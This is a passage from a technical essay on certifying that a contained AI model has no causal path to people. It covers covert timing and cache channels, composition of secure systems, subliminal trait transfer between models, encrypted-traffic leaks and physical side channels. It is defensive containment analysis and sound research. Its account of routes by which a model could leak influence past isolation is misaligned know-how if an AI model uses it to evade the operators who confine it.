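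A short message can also lead someone to open a wider channel. If the technician responds to an alert by connecting a laptop and reading the model's full records, the original limit no longer applies. To certify a limit on influence, the operator would have to count whatever people can read after an alert toward that limit, or forbid them to read it.

The number of recipients also matters. Gligor notes that channels used in parallel can add up, although the Orange Book doesn't require anyone to consider this. If copies of the model run 10,000 warehouses and each technician receives at most one bit a day, the copies could still call out all 10,000 technicians on the same night. A limit per person would allow this, so the certificate would also need a limit for the whole group.

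A very low limit lets the operator check the consequences one by one. If the system can send at most one alert a day, the operator can ask what the technician would do with an alert and without one. The worst outcomes might be a wasted trip at night and a worn compressor that nobody inspects, and the operator can plan for both. At 17 bits a day, the operator would have to work through about 100,000 possible messages, even though the channel would still be thousands of times slower than the Orange Book's limit.

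## Does isolation hold through a chain of systems?

An operator can plan for the consequences of an alert only after learning that the model can cause one. In the warehouse, the model has no direct link to a person, since it can contact only the controller. The controller has no direct link either, since it writes its settings to a log. The contractor has a link to a person, the technician, but may not know that a model chose the settings. Everyone can therefore describe their own link accurately, even though the links together connect the model to the technician.

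A containment proof that assumes effect exclusivity does not cover anything beyond the verified boundary, and a tracker cannot follow data past the first program that ignores its labels. Tracing the model's influence further requires knowing how the systems connect.

### Finding every system the model can reach

Indirect links are easy to find from a list of direct ones. The search starts with the model and adds everything that receives data from it, then everything that receives data from those systems, and so on until a round adds nothing new. The table shows this for a warehouse with a second language model, which summarises the log for the manager.

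| Round | Links followed | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model to controller | Controller |
| 2 | Controller to log | Log |
| 3 | Log to maintenance program; log to summary model | Maintenance program, summary model |
| 4 | Maintenance program to technician; summary model to manager | Technician, manager |
| 5 | Technician to log, by clearing old entries | Nothing |

A computer could do this for thousands of systems almost instantly. As with the shared resource matrix, though, the result is only as accurate as the list. If the operator doesn't know that anything reads the log, the search ends after the second round and finds no people.

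The search can also overstate the model's influence. Rushby describes a component with two isolated halves, one that only receives data from upstream and one that only sends data downstream. A diagram would show a path through this component, although no data can pass between the halves. The contractor's computer might be like this if one program archived the log and a separate one sent alerts on fixed dates. Rushby's remedy is to list the two halves as separate systems, but the operator then needs evidence that they are isolated from each other.

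### Influence through a named intermediary

Plain noninterference covers chains if the description includes every link. If the model may not influence the technician, it may not do so through the controller or the log either. Rushby points out that this is often stricter than designers want. An encryption device, for example, has to pass messages from a private side to a public network. Its designers want the message bodies to go through the encryption unit and the address headers through a checked bypass, with no other route between the two sides. Plain noninterference can't express this, because it either forbids the private side from influencing the network at all or allows it to send anything.

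A warehouse operator might similarly accept alerts only if they come from a maintenance program that engineers have examined. This policy would let the model influence the program and the program influence the technician, but would not let the model influence the technician directly. The corresponding property is called intransitive noninterference, because permitting both steps does not permit the model to bypass the program.

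In the 1980s, Haigh and Young worked out a satisfactory way to define isolation through a chain of systems. Their definition deletes only those of the model's actions that no permitted intermediary could have passed on. Rushby's version of the procedure works backwards through a history and keeps a set of parties who can still affect the technician, starting with the technician alone. If the person or program that took an action may directly influence anyone in the set, the procedure keeps the action and adds that person or program to the set. Otherwise it deletes the action.

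Suppose the model sends "high", the maintenance program checks the log, and the model sends "high" again.

| Action, latest first | Whom its author may influence in the set | Decision | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sends "high" | Nobody | Delete | Technician |
| Program checks the log | Technician | Keep | Technician, program |
| Model sends "high" | Program | Keep | Technician, program, model |

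The technician must see the same screen after the full history as after the shortened one. If the screen shows an alert as soon as the log contains two high settings, the full history produces an alert and the shortened one doesn't, so the system fails. If the screen changes only when the program runs its check, it shows "all clear" after both histories, because the program found one high setting each time.

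A system that passes this test for every history has no route to the technician except through the program. But the program could forward every setting to the technician's phone and the system would still pass. Rushby treats what the intermediaries must do as a separate problem. So passing the test can't support a claim of "no causal path", but a certifier can use the test to identify which program to examine.

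Rushby adopted Haigh and Young's definition but argued that their method of proving that a system meets it was wrong. Suppose a warehouse has two models that each store a number, and a maintenance program adds the numbers and stores the total, which a technician reads. This version is secure, but it would be insecure if the technician's screen read the two numbers directly and added them itself. Haigh and Young required any change in what the technician can see to depend only on what the technician could already see. The stored total breaks that rule because it depends on two numbers the technician can't see. Counting those numbers as visible would satisfy the rule, but the rule could then no longer distinguish the secure version from the insecure one. Rushby's rule distinguishes them by also letting the change depend on what the program can read. Rushby also checked the proof of the new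 method by computer.

### When the order of events leaks

The computer scientist Ron van der Meyden argues that Haigh and Young's definition allows flows it should block. Eggert and colleagues illustrate the objection with a five-party system, which could be a warehouse with two halls. Each hall has its own model and maintenance program, and the fifth party is a technician. Each program is allowed to learn about the model in its own hall but not the one in the other hall, and both programs are allowed to influence the technician. Once both programs have reported a high setting, the technician's screen lists the halls in the order their models first sent "high".

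| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Model 1 sends "high" | Model 2 sends "high" |
| Second action | Model 2 sends "high" | Model 1 sends "high" |
| Third action | Program 1 reports | Program 1 reports |
| Fourth action | Program 2 reports | Program 2 reports |
| Screen | Hall 1, Hall 2 | Hall 2, Hall 1 |

Haigh and Young's procedure deletes nothing from either history, because each model's action comes before a report from its own program. The histories therefore remain different, and the definition allows the screens to differ too. But neither program is allowed to receive information about which model acted first, and even combining everything the two programs are allowed to receive wouldn't reveal the order. The order must have reached the screen by some other route, perhaps through timestamps that the display software reads directly. If the technician inspects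 the first hall on the list first, the models have influenced that decision in a way that neither program could have checked.

Van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, states the principle behind the objection. If a party knows something about the others, the parties able to affect it should also know that thing once they pool their information. A stricter definition, TA-security, enforces this by giving each party an imaginary record of the most it is permitted to learn. Whenever a party acts, every party it is allowed to influence adds the action and a copy of the actor's record to its own. If two histories give the technician the same record, the technician must also see the same screen in both.

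In both histories above, the technician's record contains a report from Program 1, which has the information that Model 1 sent "high", followed by a report from Program 2, which has the same information about Model 2. The records match but the screens differ, so the system fails.

Eggert and colleagues prove that TA-security is equivalent to Haigh and Young's property plus a rule about order. Under this rule, swapping two consecutive actions must leave the technician's screen unchanged unless both actors may influence the technician or somebody who acts from that point on. Their algorithms can check either definition on a finite machine in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of states. An operator who wants to route influence through trusted programs should therefore use TA-security, the stricter definition. The definitions all agree when a policy also forbids indirect influence,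 so the operator doesn't need to choose between them for the literal claim of "no causal path".

### Connecting systems that are secure on their own

The definitions so far treat the whole chain as one machine, but different companies usually build the parts and would probably certify them separately. *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (McCullough, 1987) addresses whether secure parts remain secure when connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report McCullough co-wrote, describes two systems that are secure alone but leak once connected.

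In the warehouse, the systems could be two monitoring boxes, A and B, that receive messages from the model. Each box also sends its own messages at unpredictable times, and counts every message it sends or receives. When it stops counting, it shows the technician a light for "odd" or "even". Either light is possible however many messages the model has sent, because the box itself may have sent an odd or even number. Each box therefore has a property called deducibility security, which means the technician can't use what they see to rule out any sequence of messages from the model.

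Boxes A and B can be connected so that each sends its own messages to the other and A signals B when to stop. Every message between them then adds one to both counts.

| What happens before the boxes stop | A's count | B's count | Lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boxes exchange three messages | 3 | 3 | Odd, odd |
| The boxes exchange three messages and the model sends one to A | 4 | 3 | Even, odd |

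Without the model, the lights always match. If they differ, the technician knows the model has sent something, even though neither light alone reveals it.

The protection depended on each box being able to send another message after one from the model. If the signal to stop arrives right after the model's message, B cannot send another. McCullough's stronger property, restrictiveness, rules this out by requiring that a hidden input make no difference to how the system handles the next visible one. The definition groups states that differ only in hidden information. From any two states in a group, inputs that look alike to the observer must lead to states that also share a group. Any output possible from one state must have a counterpart from the other that looks the same to the observer. The system must also accept every input at any time, since a refusal could reveal its state.

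Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. If one part produces an output, the same part in a matching state can produce a matching output. The receiving part then gets a matching input and stays in a matching state. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer considered, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property, so their noninterference proofs can also be combined safely.

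Systems that behave unpredictably need more care. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares several properties when one system feeds another and when the second also sends data back. The table gives the results when both systems have the property, along with the result for restrictiveness.

| Property | What it requires | One-way chain | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
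| Restrictiveness | Hidden inputs don't affect how the system handles visible ones | Safe | Safe |
| Separability | Anything the technician might see is compatible with anything the model might do | Safe | Safe |
| Noninference | Removing all hidden events from a possible history leaves another possible history | Safe | Safe |
| Generalized noninterference | Changing the hidden inputs never makes what the technician saw impossible | Safe | Depends on the systems |

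Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and they gave a method for composing systems that have it. Feedback could easily arise in the warehouse. For example, the maintenance program might tell the controller to rest a worn compressor, which would change the next log entry.

Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, studied a form of noninterference that ignores whether a program stops making progress. Widely used tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce this property, but connecting two systems that satisfy it can produce an insecure one. For example, a program that stalls whenever the setting is "high" might pass such a check. If a second program reports missing messages to the technician, the technician will get an alert whenever the setting is "high".

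Under the composition theorem for restrictiveness, Brackin and colleagues allow an unverified component as long as it only receives data from its own level or below and only sends data to its own level or above. In the warehouse, the contractor's program could read the log without any certification if everything it sent stayed among machines that have no route to a person. But the program exists to alert somebody, so the theorem can't certify a chain that includes it, however carefully engineers have verified the other parts.

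### Influence through training data

A chain can also run through the training of another model. Suppose the company that makes the controllers collects logs from its customers' warehouses and uses them to train a model that answers questions from the public. The cooling model's settings would then affect the new model's weights, and through them its answers. This could happen years after the operator retired the cooling model.

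In work later published in *Nature*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that lists of numbers can pass a trait from one AI model to another, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They keep only answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They train a "student" model on those answers, without showing it the instruction about the animal, and then ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

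Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 of these answers and tested it by asking 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of responses when given the model's standard opening instructions, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed those instructions for the test.

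More serious traits can pass in the same way. In one experiment from *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher tended to hack in a game-playing task. Students trained only on its numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes.

The effect is unreliable, however. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the model, and not when they retrained all the weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that full retraining usually prevents the effect, but that restricting how far the student can change strengthens it.

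Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to share a base model, the trained model from which developers make specialised versions, for the trait to pass between them. To explain this, they showed mathematically that if two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. An operator could try to block this transfer by allowing only unrelated models to train on the log.

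Later evidence on whether the barrier would hold is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred in either direction between the unrelated OLMo and Qwen model families, and found no transfer. The largest increase was from 11.9% to 13.2%. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many more students, mostly from small Pythia models, and found weak transfer even between unrelated models. The controls were students trained on numbers from teachers without the trait.

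| Relationship between teacher and student | Students that scored above every control | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

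The largest increase between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order was 61.1 points, so the low median isn't a safe upper limit. Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. They also observed transfer in a small Pythia model when they retrained all its weights, so full retraining doesn't reliably prevent transfer.

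Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the teacher's. In Pythia, these still produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer. Someone reading the data would therefore have to notice something as slight as a few numbers appearing more often than usual.

If training on the log changes any answer the new model gives a person, the cooling model has influenced that person, so the operator can judge the literal claim without knowing how often traits transfer. Subliminal learning shows that removing suspicious content from the log wouldn't prevent this influence, and that the influence may concern something unrelated to cooling.

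The cooling log has much less room for such a signal than the experiments did. Ten thousand answers could carry about 100,000 bits even if each contained only one three-digit number. A model that chooses between two settings every hour can convey at most 8,760 bits a year. But a company that pooled a year of logs from twelve warehouses would have more than 100,000 bits.

### Who could hold a complete list?

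A list of every system downstream of the model would show whether the chain reaches a person. The list can stop once it covers a closed group, which is a set of systems that includes the model, contains no people and sends nothing outside the set. Each owner can check the links from their own systems, so nobody has to understand all of them. If the operator stopped the maintenance program and the summary model from reading the log, then the model, the controller and the log would form a closed group as far as data is concerned.

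Even an organisation that owns all the machines may not know how they connect. In May 2026, a shared internal service that isolated models at OpenAI were allowed to use became a route between them and to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the early response in July didn't know about the communication between models, although an internal team had noticed some of it in late May.

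Listing the systems in a chain is harder when the chain crosses into another company. The operator can list a contractor, but only the contractor knows which suppliers receive its data, and only those suppliers know where they send it. Each company would have to disclose its links and report every new one. If one company refused, the list would be incomplete, and the operator would have to assume that the undisclosed links led to a person.

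An operator who certifies a limit on how much information leaves the model doesn't need a list of downstream systems. Later systems can't add information about the model's choices, so if the settings convey at most 24 bits a day, everyone downstream combined can learn at most 24 bits a day about those choices. This holds for a chain of any length, including links nobody has discovered. But an unknown link could still lead to an alarm or to a model that talks to millions of people.

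Stored data creates a further problem because the list must include systems that don't exist yet. Nobody can know who will read a log in ten years, but an operator can know where the copies are. If the only copy is on one machine and the operator erases it every month, the list can be complete. Once the contractor has a copy, the operator alone can no longer make sure the list is complete.

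## Can timing and physical effects be excluded?

A complete list of downstream systems shows where data can go, but a model can also affect people by changing when something happens. Take the version of the warehouse that passed its unwinding proof, in which the maintenance program ignores the log and sends the same alert every thirtieth day. Suppose this program shares a server with the model, and the alert is due just before technicians change shifts at five o'clock. If the model is idle, the alert arrives at 4:59 and the day technician deals with it, but if the model is busy, it slows the server and the alert arrives at 5:01, so the night technician gets the job.

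The alert's text is the same either way, but its arrival time carries one bit of information about the model and determines who checks the compressors. The proof did not cover this because its description of what the technician sees included the date but not the minute.

A model with finer control could convey more. Choosing the minute of the day when the alert arrived would convey about 10.5 bits, and choosing the second would convey about 16.4. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of a single visible action can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information. The only limit is how precisely somebody can measure the time.

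### Why proofs leave out time

The histories in the noninterference equation list actions in order, without their durations. The containment and seL4 proofs also leave out timing. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) explain that the kernel's verification "has no concept of time" and so can't support any claim about timing channels.

Adding time to a proof is difficult because nobody outside the chip's manufacturer knows exactly how long an instruction takes. A processor's published description specifies what each instruction does. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023), this description deliberately omits the details that determine speed, so that the same software runs on many chips and manufacturers can improve them. Even a complete description would be far too complex for formal reasoning.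 The seL4 team at first considered a proof about timing infeasible.

### How a shared processor carries information

Much of the variation in speed comes from caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. Two programs that take turns on a processor share its caches, so one can detect what the other did. The receiver first fills the cache with its own data. The sender then runs and either uses a lot of memory, which pushes the receiver's data out, or does very little. When the receiver runs again, it times how long its data takes to load, and a slow load means that the sender used a lot of memory.

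Other parts of a processor can be used in the same way, including the branch predictor, which uses a program's past behavior to predict what it will do next. According to a recollection on Multicians, a site about the early operating system Multics, there is a timing channel between two programs whenever one may have to wait because of what the other does with a shared resource.

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) measured such channels on seL4. In one test, two programs had separate parts of the cache but shared one copy of the kernel. The sender made one of three requests to the kernel, or none, and the receiver measured how much of the kernel's part of the cache had changed. This channel carried 395 bits per second, about four times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate, between programs that count as isolated under the kernel's proof.

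### Time protection

Ge and colleagues' remedy, time protection, makes the operating system either divide each shared part of the hardware between partitions or reset it whenever the processor switches partitions. The operating system can divide the large caches because it controls which areas of memory, and therefore of the cache, each partition uses. It can't divide the smaller caches and the branch predictor this way, so it resets them at every switch. Each partition also gets its own copy of the kernel and its own interrupts.

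Resetting a cache creates another channel, because it takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data. Ge and colleagues found that the length of this delay revealed 1.4 bits per switch on an Arm processor. The kernel therefore always waits until a fixed time has passed, chosen to cover the slowest possible reset.

| Time to switch partitions, in microseconds | Intel | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1.6 |
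| Time protection, before the extra wait | 30 | 27 to 31 |
| Time protection, with the extra wait | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Emptying every cache instead | 271 | 414 |

A partition typically runs for at least 10,000 microseconds before a switch, so even a padded switch takes up less than 1% of the processor's time. Having only part of the cache can slow a program further. In tests beside a program that constantly probed the caches, one benchmark ran 5.5% slower with time protection. Another ran 5.8% faster, because the probing program could no longer push the benchmark's data out of the cache.

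With these measures, the 395-bit channel almost disappeared. But one of the Intel processor's caches still leaked about 0.05 bits per measurement, down from 2.7. Switching off the prefetcher, which loads data before a program requests it, removed most of the remaining leak, so Ge and colleagues attribute the leak to it. The processor had no instruction to reset the prefetcher.

### What has been proved about time protection

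Buckley and colleagues found a way to reason about timing without predicting how long anything takes. They prove that when a program runs, the parts of the hardware that could affect its speed hold no trace of another partition's secrets, so the program can't learn anything about them by timing itself. They record every address the kernel might touch and allow for those addresses to be accessed in any order, so they don't need to know the exact order in which the processor uses memory.

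Under their theorem, no partition can learn another's secrets through the processor's hidden state if the kernel touches only addresses that belong to the current partition and switches partitions correctly, and if the hardware behaves as specified. A computer has checked the theorem, but nobody has yet finished proving that seL4 meets its conditions. In September 2026, Sison's *Where are we with Time Protection?* reported that this work was still in progress for both the kernel's abstract description and its C code. In the first attempt, each memory read had to update the set of permitted addresses. This broke at least 685 steps in existing proofs, many of which relied on reads changing nothing. The team now fixes the set in advance.

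The attempt at a proof has already exposed a mistake. Ge and colleagues loaded the kernel's remaining shared data into the cache at every switch, expecting this to leave the cache in the same state each time. Buckley and colleagues found that it doesn't, because the resulting state depends on undocumented rules for what the cache discards.

The hardware side depends on a new instruction called fence.t, which resets the processor's hidden state in a fixed time. Researchers have built it into an open-source processor that uses RISC-V, a freely available instruction set. In *fence.t.s* (2024), Wistoff, Heiser and Benini adapted it to a faster type of processor that runs instructions out of order, which reduced performance by 1.0%. But the processors in ordinary servers don't have it. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, states on its project page *Time Protection* that complete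 time protection isn't possible on present hardware. A RISC-V task group is considering the instruction, and the company PlanV plans to verify its implementation. Until then, the proofs "rely entirely on a new hardware–software contract", as Sison writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026).

Buckley and colleagues also assume a single processor core. Programs running at the same time on different cores can signal to each other by competing for the connection to memory, and time protection doesn't prevent this. The assumption excludes the large, busy servers on which most language models run, but a small gateway computer between the model and the controller could meet it.

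Even one-way communication inside a computer can leak backwards. Suppose a thermometer program writes its readings to memory that the model can read but not change. When the model reads them, it can push other data out of the cache, which slows the thermometer program. Sison reports that having the kernel copy the data between separate areas of memory closes this channel, but adds roughly 19 to 34% to the time for each block of memory. A fibre-optic one-way link between two computers avoids the problem because the computers share no cache.

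### Giving each program its own clock

A program can't detect a delay if it has no way to tell the time. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner of MITRE traced covert channels to the perception of time by a borrowed program and by its author. He proposed showing each a virtual time that depended only on its own activity. If the maintenance program's clock advanced one tick for every thousand instructions the program ran, the clock would show the same time when the program finished, however much the model had slowed the server.

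Later researchers built systems that work this way. Ge and colleagues describe one, Determinator, that gives programs only virtual time. Another, StopWatch, runs three copies of a system and releases each output at the median of their three times. It works but greatly reduces performance.

The difficulty is that users also have a sense of time outside the system, according to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides on Lipner's paper. The maintenance program may record that it sent the alert at 4:59, but a technician with a watch knows that it arrived at 5:01. Lipner saw this as a weakness in a scheme for protecting secrets from other programs. It nearly defeats a claim that a system has no causal path to human beings, because every observer has a clock and would be affected by the delay even without one.

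### Releasing output at fixed times

Controlling when the output leaves is more useful. The warehouse could send each alert to a separate small computer that holds it until six o'clock by its own clock, then releases it. If the alert is always ready by then, its arrival time no longer depends on the model. This delays an alert by about an hour once a month.

The cooling settings also need a rule for late answers. A gateway might send a setting every hour, repeating the previous setting if the model hasn't produced a new one. The timing then carries no information. A late answer can still change which setting the controller receives, but that effect is already counted in the 24 bits a day that the settings can convey.

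Some systems can neither wait for the slowest possible answer nor make up a substitute. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a method that delays outputs so that their timing reveals only a bounded amount of information. The method can meet any chosen bound, but it reduces performance.

A simple mitigator of this type predicts that an output will be ready every minute and releases one each minute. It holds any output that is ready early until the next scheduled release. If an output isn't ready in time, the mitigator doubles the interval from then on. An observer who knows these rules can therefore work out every release time just from knowing which scheduled releases the mitigator missed.

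There can't be many misses, because each one doubles the wait before the next. The first k misses take at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 minutes, so in T minutes there are at most log₂(T + 1) of them. Each one either falls on one of the T minutes or never happens, which gives at most T + 1 possibilities. The timing can therefore convey no more than

(log₂(T + 1))² bits.

With the mitigator, a model could leak about 361 bits in a year and fewer than 500 in ten years. Without it, a model that could choose each minute whether to send something could convey 525,600 bits a year. But after ten misses, the mitigator's interval is 1,024 minutes, so the controller would get a new setting only about every 17 hours. A mitigator would normally need some way to speed up again, which would allow more leakage.

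The bound limits how much an observer can learn, but each missed release time is still an effect of the model. To claim "no causal path", the operator must release output at fixed times and send a substitute when the output is late. The clock and the release software must also run where the model can't slow them.

### What encrypted traffic reveals about language models

Language models usually send an answer in pieces as they write it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone watching the network can still see the size of each piece and when it was sent. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to pick out conversations on a chosen topic from these patterns, and tested them on 28 popular models. Many classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines the share of relevant conversations found with the share of selections that were correct.

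McDonald and Bar Or also considered a more realistic case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on a sensitive topic such as money laundering. For many models, the attack could still identify 5 to 20% of the sensitive conversations with no false alarms. They tested three defences, which were adding random padding, sending several pieces of the response together and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

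Random padding was unlikely to be enough. Lampson pointed out in 1973 that a suitable code can get information through a noisy channel as long as the sender has some effect on it, however small. The people in the Whisper Leak tests weren't using a code, but their conversations had enough structure to serve as one.

The warehouse has a similar leak if it encrypts its settings without padding them, because "high" is two letters shorter than "normal". A network engineer who saw an unusual run of short messages might investigate without decrypting any of them. The operator can remove the leak entirely by making both messages the same length and sending one every hour. This is harder for a chatbot because its answers vary widely in length and its users don't want every answer to take as long as the longest one.

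### Heat, sound and radio waves

Buckley and colleagues exclude channels that use temperature, power, sound or electromagnetic waves, on the grounds that they generally require somebody to be near the machine. This reason doesn't apply in a warehouse when people are working near the machine, as they usually are.

These channels don't need a network, so they can cross an air gap, meaning the absence of any network connection between two computers.

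A channel of this kind needs a receiver to carry a message, such as a program on a phone that listens to the computer's fan and decodes changes in its noise. Ge and colleagues distinguish a covert channel in the narrow sense, where the sender and receiver collude, from a side channel, where an attacker spies on a sender that isn't trying to communicate. In both cases, the receiver is used to collect information. If nobody in the building is running such a program, an operator can reasonably say that the fan isn't leaking the model's data.

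### Can an unaware person be a receiver?

The operator can't use the same argument to show that the fan has no effect on anyone. A worker irritated by the noise may move to another desk without decoding anything, just as a technician may phone someone about a log full of unreadable characters.

Taken literally, "no causal path" covers anything a person observes, so it includes this worker. An operator could leave the worker out by counting only receivers that are malicious code waiting for a signal, as in Gligor's cheque-printing example.

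Limiting the claim to effects that a person can perceive is not enough to exclude timing. Nobody will notice that a server took 30 microseconds longer to respond, but software can turn a delay that small into a visible event.

Suppose a monitoring program contacts the server once a minute and calls a technician if the reply misses a deadline. If replies are spread evenly over a one-second window around that deadline, a delay of 30 microseconds makes about 30 in a million replies late, which adds about 16 calls a year. An operator who wants to ignore effects that people can't perceive therefore has to show that no nearby device reacts to them.

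### What would settle the question

Proof could settle most of the question about timing inside a computer. This would require researchers to finish the seL4 proof down to the C code, manufacturers to sell a processor with a verified reset instruction, and the operator to run the gateway on that processor and release every output by an independent clock.

Heat, sound and power use need to be measured. An inspector could switch the model between heavy and light work at random while recording all three wherever people or other devices are present. Ge and colleagues' test for timing channels would suit these records. They estimate how much the measurements reveal about the sender, then shuffle the measurements 100 times to find the range of apparent leakage that chance alone produces. An estimate above that range is evidence of a channel.

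A result within the range is weaker evidence, since Ge and colleagues acknowledge that sampled data can never prove that a leak doesn't exist. The inspector could certify that any physical effect was too small for the instruments to detect under the conditions tested, but would need a proof about the building to certify that there was no effect at all.

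## Can a model's output be used without opening a path to people?

Even if an inspector found no measurable heat, noise or delay, the model would still affect people through the cooling setting it outputs. The operator bought the model to control the warehouse temperature, which affects how long the stock keeps, how fast the compressors wear out and how warmly the staff dress. A model whose output changed nothing would satisfy noninterference, but the operator would have no reason to buy it.

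Designers of systems that protect secrets have the same problem. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of releasing an average salary, which depends on every confidential salary in the database. A password checker that rejects a guess also reveals that the password is something else. Strict noninterference forbids both, so designers write exceptions into the policy. An AI operator who does the same can claim only that the model has no causal path to people except through those exceptions, and the value of that claim depends on what the exceptions allow.

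### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification is a deliberate exception that lets secret information out under stated conditions. Endorsement is a similar exception that lets untrusted data affect something protected. The warehouse needs an endorsement because the model is untrusted and the controller drives heavy machinery. The operator lets the controller act on the model's chosen setting as if it came from a trusted source.

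Some systems also need a declassification. If the model read a customer's confidential delivery schedule before choosing its settings, the log would reveal something about the schedule, so letting the contractor read the log would require one.

An exception that says only "the controller may use the setting" is too vague. Sabelfeld and Sands classify exceptions by what information is released, who controls its release, where in the system this happens and when. They suggest asking the same questions about endorsement. The table gives the answers for a warehouse whose operator has replaced "high" and "normal" with five settings.

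| Question | A rule for the warehouse | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| What may pass? | A whole number from 1 to 5 | The model could send text |
| Who controls the exception? | The operator, who fixed the rule before installing the model | The model could give itself more settings |
| Where does it apply? | Only between the gateway and the controller | Another program could pass the number on to a person |
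| When does it apply? | Once an hour, on the hour | The model could change the setting every second |

Leaving out even one answer can defeat the exception. In an example from Sabelfeld and Sands, a policy lets a shop reveal up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase, but doesn't specify who chooses the digits. An attacker who can choose them could ask for four new digits each time and have all sixteen after four purchases.

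A rule that restricts only what may pass would also permit the technician's alert. Delimited release, for example, lists the values that may get out, and a program complies if its visible results stay the same whenever those values do. Suppose the operator lists the model's settings, intending to let them reach a controller. The alert depends on the model only through those settings, so the warehouse complies even though the technician still gets called out. Listing the settings in effect lets them reach everyone.

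An exception in one part of a program can also hide a leak in another. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a program that publishes the square of a secret without permission, but contains a marked exception for the same square in a branch that never runs. Delimited release accepts this program because it collects exceptions from all the code, including that branch.

### Keeping the model away from its own exception

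In 2001, Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification, which limits an attacker's power over an exception. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic explain in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* that attackers must not be able to control what information a system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches.

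Their example is a program that copies a secret into a public variable if a switch is on. An attacker who can flip the switch controls whether the secret is released, and one who can replace the secret with a different one controls what is released. The release is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

A robust release can still be a bad idea. A program that publishes every salary on the first of the month is robust if nobody can interfere with it. Myers and colleagues say robustness isn't meant to be a complete test of whether a release is secure.

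For trust, Sabelfeld and Sands suggest "robust endorsement", under which untrusted data should not influence the decision to endorse. An operator could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose the gateway accepts one setting an hour but allows more in an emergency. If the model declares the emergency, it decides when the limit applies. If a thermometer in the warehouse triggers the emergency, the model could still cause one by letting the warehouse warm up. A thermometer outside the building would be a better trigger, because the model can't change the temperature there.

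The agent built in LLMbda has a similar weakness if the model isn't trusted. Its language model writes the plan, including any exceptions (endorsements). Garby and colleagues point out that it does so before the agent reads outside data, so a malicious web page can't influence the exceptions. But an operator who distrusts the model would need a person or an ordinary program to write them instead.

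### Endorsing what the sender could not read

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, found that endorsement can also go wrong when a value contains information its sender couldn't read. They imagine an auction where Alice and Bob send sealed bids to an auctioneer. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the rules let him submit a bid computed as "Alice's bid plus one". He wins at the lowest possible price without learning what she offered. The auctioneer mistakenly endorses the result as if Bob had chosen the number himself.

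The proposed remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a system endorse a value only if the party supplying the value could have read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification.

A cooling model could use Bob's trick if the gateway accepted relative settings. Suppose the next hall's setting is confidential. The command "one higher than the next hall" would reveal something about that setting in this hall's log, even though the model never saw it. An auditor therefore couldn't assume that the log contained only the model's own choices. The gateway can prevent this by accepting only plain numbers, since the model can't calculate the right number without reading the other hall's setting.

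*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) defines all these properties by comparing a real attacker with a weaker, imaginary one. A program has one of these properties if every attack by the real attacker produces the same result as some attack by the weaker one.

| Property | Can the weaker attacker change untrusted data? | Can the weaker attacker read public data? |
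|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Only by supplying values of their own | No |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Only by supplying values of their own | Yes |

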